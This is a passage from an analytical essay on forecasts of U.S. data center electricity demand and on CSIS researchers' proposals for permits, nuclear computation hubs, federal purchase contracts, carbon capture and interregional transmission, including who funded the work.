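Forecasts of this kind have failed before. In 1999, the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020, but data centers still used only 4.4% in 2023. Developers built hundreds of power plants that nobody needed, and investors lost money.

Sattler (2026), in *To Build a Reliable and Affordable Grid, We Need Better Data*, made a similar complaint about today's plans. Sandra Sattler models energy systems at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group. She wrote that many data center proposals are speculative and that developers often keep the details secret, including the location. A developer can also ask several utilities about the same project, and each may then plan for it. If utilities overestimate demand, the households and businesses whose electricity bills pay for the grid could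 end up paying for fossil fuel plants with no customers.

*Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026), an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, weighed this against the opposite mistake, a forecast that is too low, which raises the risk of blackouts. McGeady's October brief had already called the lack of official statistics on data centers a glaring gap. Such statistics would be valuable by the test in Majkut's thesis, because utilities are deciding now how much to build.

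DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had just shown that it could train a strong model with much less computing than people expected, and some investors concluded that the world would need fewer data centers. McGeady and colleagues replied that sudden gains in efficiency were normal in a growing industry. These gains might hurt particular companies, they wrote, but demand for computing would keep rising over the long term.

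Whether this is right depends on how strongly people respond to cheaper AI. Total electricity use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks, so if the energy per task halves, total use rises only if people run more than twice as many tasks. They may, but the paper gives no estimate. McGeady himself had pointed out in October that efficiency gains had slowed the growth of data centers' electricity use for two decades.

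Since then, forecasts have mostly gone up. Fortune (2026) reported that NERC, the organization that oversees the reliability of the North American grid, expected summer peak demand to grow by more than 224 GW over ten years, 69% more growth than it had forecast the year before. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because NERC compiles its numbers from the plans of utilities and grid operators, which can include the speculative projects that worry Sattler.

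Current growth is a better test. Arshad (2026), in *A 'mismatch in timing'*, reported an estimate by the insurance broker Howden that data center demand was growing by 19% a year, against 2% for the grid. At 19% a year, annual use would rise from 176 TWh in 2023 to about 595 TWh in 2030, an increase of some 420 TWh. An increase of 800 TWh would require growth of nearly 28% a year. This evidence suggests an increase in the lower range worked out above, about half of the paper's headline figure.

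Measurements of actual use are scarcer. PBS News' *Study reveals energy demands and emissions of America's data centers* (2026) covered a Harvard study of the 400 largest sites, which used nearly 2% of the nation's electricity between May 2024 and April 2025 and caused over 25 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions. That share is not directly comparable with the Berkeley estimate of 4.4%, which includes smaller data centers. The share also varies widely by state. Aldern (2026), in *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, reported that very large data centers alone took 10% or more of the electricity sold in at least four states, which fits the CSIS paper's emphasis on regional shortages.

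If demand in 2030 falls short of 80 GW, both sides will be able to claim they were right. Skeptics will say that companies wanted less power than they had announced. Majkut and his coauthors wrote that the biggest risk to the forecast was the power sector's ability to meet the demand, so they could answer that companies wanted the power but could not get it. Waiting times and the amount developers pay to avoid them would help settle the question. For now, this evidence favors the CSIS view. According to Arshad, large technology companies were turning to their own gas plants in late 2026, which they would have little reason to do if the grid could connect them quickly.

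### Who paid for the research

The web version of CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* ends by thanking OpenAI for its "generous support." OpenAI needs enormous amounts of electricity, and the paper discusses its Stargate data center project as an example. It recommends faster permits and public money for power lines, both of which would help OpenAI. None of this makes the paper's figures wrong, and many came from Berkeley or from federal statistics. But where the authors had to choose, as with the 800 TWh, they chose in a way that made the problem look bigger.

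McGeady's October brief had a different backer, the Clean Grid Initiative, alongside general funding from CSIS. Howden, an insurance broker, has a commercial interest in the risks of large projects. Among the skeptics, the Union of Concerned Scientists relies on donations from individuals and foundations, and it campaigns for renewable energy and against new fossil fuel plants. Its warning about unneeded gas plants supports that campaign, much as a warning about scarce power serves OpenAI's interests.

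### What Majkut has argued since

Reporters began to cite Majkut as interest in the subject grew. CSIS lists a Forbes article from November 27, 2025, and a Politico article from May 26, 2026. His own writing gives the fullest account of his position.

In his November 2025 paper for the Aspen Economic Strategy Group, Majkut still called electricity "the primary bottleneck constraining AI growth." He gave a range of 50 to 84 GW for AI data centers in 2030, while the March paper had given only the top figure. He also wrote that rapid growth in demand "should be good news," as long as utilities could meet it at a reasonable price.

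In an article for the Hitachi Research Institute, he, McGeady and Callis expected data centers to expand at a "slower for longer" pace because politics and construction would hold back the power system. This forecast fits the 2026 growth figures better than the March paper's 800 TWh does. It also implies that the bottleneck would spread American AI's growth over more years, whereas in the March paper it might stop that growth. Neither paper includes an estimate of how much ground the United States would lose to China as a result, although the March paper's title warns of that danger.

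They wrote that the immediate needs of AI "will take precedence over emissions reductions," and that this was the right choice for the country, because a power system unable to grow for AI could never grow enough to replace oil and gas in cars, heating and industry. In the Aspen paper, Majkut calculated that the plants then planned for 2025 would emit 75 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, 80% less than the existing grid. But gas made up only 4.4 GW of the 63 GW planned for that year, and the March paper had found between 30 and 70 GW of new gas plants on the way by 2030. If those plants run around the clock for data centers, the new supply will emit much more per kilowatt-hour than he calculated. Majkut also warned that total emissions could rise if the government uses emergency powers to keep coal plants open.

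## Proposals for power supply and the grid

AI is a national priority, but under the Federal Power Act the states set retail electricity rates and decide what their utilities build. In their March 2025 paper, McGeady and colleagues therefore recommended that federal agencies clear obstacles and pay part of the cost, so that states would have better options and keep those powers. They separated measures for before and after 2030, because a power plant that nobody had started planning would hardly matter before then.

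### Permits, Northern Virginia and co-location

The authors expected new demand until 2030 to depend almost entirely on projects already under way, mostly gas, solar and batteries, so permits were the main thing Washington could speed up. They wanted the administration to use the energy emergency President Trump had declared for pipelines, transmission lines and power plants of every kind. They gave priority to projects for Northern Virginia, including wind farms off the Virginia coast and high-voltage lines that PJM had approved but state permitting was delaying. They saw little need for emergency orders to keep coal plants open, since most owners already had good reason to keep running them.

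Co-location at existing nuclear plants was a harder question, because it affects other customers as if the reactor had suddenly closed. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission and wholesale power sales, had rejected one such deal at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, but on narrow grounds that did not settle the question for other plants.

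McGeady and colleagues suggested letting the Department of Energy approve these deals case by case, perhaps until 2030. One option was to approve a deal only if its backers had firm plans and committed money to start building an equal amount of new generation. This would protect ratepayers less than it seems to, because the data center would get its power at once, while everyone else in the region would pay higher prices for the years it took to build the replacement. A 1 GW reactor counts for 0.95 GW at the peak, so replacing it with gas takes about 1.2 GW of new plants, which the turbine backlog would probably delay until 2030 or later.

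According to CSIS's *What's at Stake in FERC's Large Load Proposal?*, the Department of Energy directed FERC in October 2025 to start writing standard rules for connecting loads above 20 megawatts, including co-located ones. FERC then issued show-cause orders, which require grid operators to justify their existing rules or change them. In *Large Load Reform*, Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist compared the operators' policies with those orders and found some operators much further from compliance than others. General rules have largely replaced the idea of a temporary window for individual deals.

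The 2025 paper also favored private grids, in which a data center and its power plants have no connection to the public system. It asked Washington to confirm that FERC has no authority over such grids, and left it to the states to legalize them. It argued that private grids would put no financial risk on ratepayers. Ratepayers would indeed bear no risk for the wires, but private grids still compete with utilities for scarce gas turbines. Levine (2026) made a broader objection in *Bypassing the grid won't save us from having to build more*, written for the Niskanen Center. Levine accepted that co-location may help industries willing to pay for it, but argued that long-distance lines, unlike co-location, can keep power affordable and reliable for everyone.

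### Nuclear hubs and who pays for overruns

McGeady and colleagues made nuclear power central to their plans for the years after 2030. They expected shortages of land and permits to limit solar in the East, and competition between power plants and exporters to raise the price of gas. China had built 27 reactors in a decade, while the United States had built two.

Their main proposal was the "nuclear computation hub." A state energy office, a data center company and a power company would apply together, proposing a site for a 2 GW data center and at least 2 GW of reactors. The winners would receive federal loan guarantees, grants for early site work, help paying for power lines, and faster permits. Gas, solar or other plants could supply the data center while the reactors were being built.

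Reactors are hard to finance because their costs can rise far above budget. The two newest, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, cost $32 billion, including $18 billion in overruns. Few utilities can risk that much, and state regulators do not want to pass such costs on to ratepayers.

The proposed solution was a federal purchase contract, a tool Congress had already created for transmission lines. The Department of Energy would agree to buy power from a reactor before construction started, so that the developer could show lenders a guaranteed customer and borrow against the contract. As the work advanced and other buyers came forward, the department would sell them its share, ideally until it had none left. The goal was to sign enough contracts to have 10 GW of new reactors, about ten large ones, under construction by 2030.

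The government's exposure depends on the price at which it can resell the power. For each gigawatt running all year, its annual gain or loss is

$$(p_{\text{resale}} - p_{\text{contract}}) \times 8.76 \text{ million megawatt-hours}$$

Suppose it agrees to pay $80 per megawatt-hour and can resell at only $60. It loses about $175 million a year on each gigawatt, or $1.75 billion on all ten. If the price rises to $100, it gains the same amount. (These prices are only an illustration.)

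Construction overruns are a separate risk. Under the contract, the government pays for electricity, so it owes no more if the reactor costs twice as much to build. McGeady and colleagues wanted contracts at market rates. They would let the parties share some risk but ruled out "a form of cost overrun insurance," so most of the overrun would fall on the developer and its investors. Vogtle's new reactors have a combined output of about 2.2 GW. At the same cost per gigawatt, 10 GW would cost roughly $145 billion, including some $80 billion of overruns.

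This is the weakest part of the plan. A purchase contract guarantees a buyer, but buyers should already be easy to find, since by the paper's own account data center companies are desperate for power. Investors fear the cost of construction, and the contract leaves that risk with them. The loan guarantees would probably shift part of it to taxpayers, even though the plan keeps it out of the contracts, because the Treasury repays the lenders if overruns bankrupt a developer.

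The best reply is that the next reactors should cost less. The executive who oversaw the end of the Vogtle project has called the construction risk "exaggerated" after the lessons learned there, and a series of ten reactors would let builders apply those lessons. The authors also pointed out that the country completed 43 reactors between 1982 and 1991. But utilities had ordered most of those by the early 1970s, so they are better evidence that the country can build many reactors than that it can build them quickly.

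### Power lines, local consent and the bill

McGeady and colleagues wanted the energy secretary to have wide discretion to designate pipelines and power lines as in the national interest. Federal approval would come with federal money, through grants, cheap loans or purchase contracts. Their example was the Piedmont Reliability Project in Maryland, a power line that PJM had approved but that faced political resistance in the state.

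An older dispute over a transmission line illustrates the obstacles to such proposals. CSIS's *Strategic Thinking on Electric Transmission in the Age of AI* describes the line, which was meant partly to serve Northern Virginia. Repeated studies found that its benefits to consumers far exceeded its cost, but Pennsylvania's utility commission rejected it in 2021 because Pennsylvania ratepayers would not benefit. Federal courts overturned that decision in 2023, but by then the line probably would not be built.

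The commission had reason to object, since its job is to look after Pennsylvanians. Federal money would help with such objections by lowering the bill in states that a line merely crosses, but it would do much less for landowners who do not want the towers. In their earlier paper *The Power System Benefits of Interregional Transmission*, Majkut and McGeady preferred to work through the regional grid operators, partly because that preserved state influence over where lines go. By 2025 they were more willing to override the states.

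Who should pay is just as contentious. In *Do data centers shift costs to normal utility customers?*, Maize reported a Union of Concerned Scientists estimate that connecting data centers had cost customers in seven PJM states more than $4.3 billion in one year. McGeady and colleagues, who also worried about these customers, proposed spending the $2.4 billion they said was left in a federal grid fund on lines for data centers, and asked Congress for more. But taxpayers and ratepayers are mostly the same people, and the biggest beneficiaries would be some of the world's richest companies.

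The paper argued that grid costs are hard to assign to one customer because many others benefit from the same lines. Regulators have begun to assign them anyway. According to the Belfer Center's *Project on Grid Integration*, a new Virginia tariff makes large electricity customers pay 85% of transmission capacity costs while they build up to full demand. Utility Dive's *Trendline on Transmission* also lists an order requiring Dominion, the utility serving Northern Virginia, to charge some transmission costs directly to data centers. If such rules spread, the case for federal subsidy weakens, at least for lines that mainly serve data centers.

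### The 2025 strategy and the place of climate

Later in 2025, Majkut's Aspen paper, *An Energy Strategy for National Renewal*, made these proposals part of a wider plan for an energy policy that would serve economic growth, competition with China, and the climate together. Majkut cited research in which a 50% fall in natural gas prices raised manufacturing employment by only 0.6%, and he did not claim that cheap energy alone would bring factories back. He was more worried that companies might be unable to get enough power in time.

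He repeated the call for federal investment in long-distance power lines and for 10 GW of nuclear contracts, this time without the 2030 deadline. States underinvest in these lines, he argued, because each pays for benefits that go largely to its neighbors. He wanted one federal agency to approve interstate power lines, as FERC already does for interstate gas pipelines.

Two further recommendations concerned carbon. The first was to make new gas plants "ready" for carbon capture, which can remove up to 90% of a plant's emissions. Developers would leave room for the equipment, plan for its extra power and water, and build near places where they could store the captured carbon dioxide. In return they would get faster permits. The second was a national standard for measuring the carbon emitted to make a product. American factories often emit less than Chinese ones, and exporters could use the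 standard to prove it as the European Union and others start charging for carbon at the border. Majkut hoped that reliable accounting would also build trust for broader climate policies, a much slower route than the carbon tax he had promoted at Niskanen.

Climate change was part of this strategy, but not its top priority. Majkut wrote that the response to it "cannot meaningfully compromise America's economic security or technological competitiveness." He expected any extra emissions from strategic industries to be modest compared with the national total and negligible compared with the growth in other countries' emissions.

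Majkut put the emissions of gas power at 486 grams per kilowatt-hour, including fuel supply and construction, so 1 GW running all year would emit about 4.3 million tons. The 30 to 70 GW of new gas plants expected by 2030 would emit between 130 and 300 million tons a year if they ran constantly, or about 2.5% to 6% of the 5,200 million tons he gave for the country in 2021. The net increase would be smaller, because the plants will not all run constantly and some will replace coal. Calling the increase "modest" is fair at the lower end of this range. At the upper end, it would undo a sizable part of the drop in annual emissions since 2007, which he put at 930 million tons, and gas plants last for decades. His comparison with other countries is less persuasive, since nearly every country could use it to excuse its own emissions.

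In the March paper, McGeady and colleagues proposed dropping the clean electricity requirements for data centers on federal land so that developers could include gas and build faster. President Biden had set these requirements shortly before leaving office, when he ordered agencies to find federal sites for data centers. The clean supply had to be new, match the data center's use hour by hour, and come from where the grid could deliver it. President Trump revoked Biden's order in July 2025, which ended the requirements.

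Majkut's partial answer to the resulting emissions is to build gas plants that are ready for carbon capture. This is useful because it makes capture cheaper to add later, but the emissions continue until someone pays for the equipment, pipelines and storage. Without a carbon price or a rule requiring capture, the plant's owner has little reason to do so beyond the existing tax credits.

### Power lines as a hedge

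In September 2026, Majkut's program turned to the grid with a series of events. CSIS's *Powering America* featured Nick Elliot, who handles power at the White House National Energy Dominance Council, in the first discussion, on September 15. On September 29, Majkut, Abhinav Subramaniam and Chelsey Gilchrist published the CSIS commentary "Wrong Place, Right Line: Interregional Transmission as a Hedge Against Uncertain Large Loads."

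The title refers to a problem that has grown with the AI boom. Developers want power within months or a few years, while most transmission planning and construction takes five to ten years, according to *Transmission Planning with Large Loads*, a report from ESIG, a group of power system specialists. Many proposed data centers are never built. According to Brattle's *Transmission Planning with Large Loads* (2026), this attrition and the uncertainty about location undermine traditional planning methods. A utility can spend its customers' money on transmission for a data center that is then built elsewhere.

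Why would a line between regions help? Suppose that four regions each have an even chance of getting a 2 GW data center, and that the outcomes are independent. If each region prepares alone, together they need 8 GW of spare effective capacity. If strong lines connect them, 6 GW is enough unless all four data centers arrive, and the chance of that is

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \tfrac{1}{16} \approx 6\%$$

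The lines have replaced 2 GW of power plants with a small risk of shortage, and planners did not have to guess which regions would get the data centers. In his thesis, Majkut estimated the value of information that arrives before a decision. Grid planners often have to decide without that information, and a hedge such as these lines reduces the cost of guessing wrong.

The saving depends heavily on the four outcomes being independent. If AI keeps booming, all four data centers may come, and the regions will need the full 8 GW. If the boom collapses, none will come, and both the plants and the lines may be too big. Interregional transmission is therefore a good hedge against uncertainty about where demand will appear, but a much weaker one against uncertainty about how much there will be. It also can't shorten most of today's queues, because the lines take too long to build.

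These lines have other uses, so they are less risky to build than a substation for one customer. MIT Sloan's *Why Interregional Transmission Matters* (2026) presents evidence that they lower costs and emissions and improve reliability, and that better connections to Texas could have prevented much of its trouble with blackouts. Grid congestion added $12 billion to wholesale power costs in 2024, according to a draft federal study covered in Howland's *What can best ease transmission bottlenecks?* (2026). Another study, reported in Howland's *Transmission expansion could spur billions in savings, especially in PJM* (2026), found that about a dozen projects in the eastern grid could help meet new demand and lower retail rates.

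One reason companies build so few transmission lines, despite their value, is that some companies lose money when power can move freely. In *Transmission lowers US generation costs but generator incentives are not aligned*, Ham et al. (2026) used hourly data on American power plants to estimate that removing limits on moving power between places would cut generation costs by billions of dollars a year. It would also lower the profits of some generators, particularly on the East Coast. Those generators have a financial reason to delay new lines and some influence over how the grid is run. Majkut discussed such incentives with the economist Catherine Hausman on September 24, at an event on the economics of transmission in CSIS's *Powering America* series.

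Majkut had asked in 2025 for federal money for interregional lines, and it was arriving by late 2026. In November the Department of Energy offered up to $2.8 billion in conditional financing for a 106-mile line in Wyoming between the eastern and western grids (Patel, 2026, *DOE Offers $2.8B Conditional Loan for 1.8-GW Wyoming Link*). Federally funded projects could together raise the capacity between the two grids, which is now very small, by 440% (Howland, 2026, *DOE-funded transmission projects could boost East-West transfer capacity 440%*). The Wyoming line would carry 1.8 GW, slightly less than one data center in the nuclear hub proposal would need.

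The North Plains Connector, another line between separate grids, has financial support from the Energy Department and several utilities but still needs the states' approval, according to Canary Media's *This novel power line could link 3 grids across 3 time zones*.
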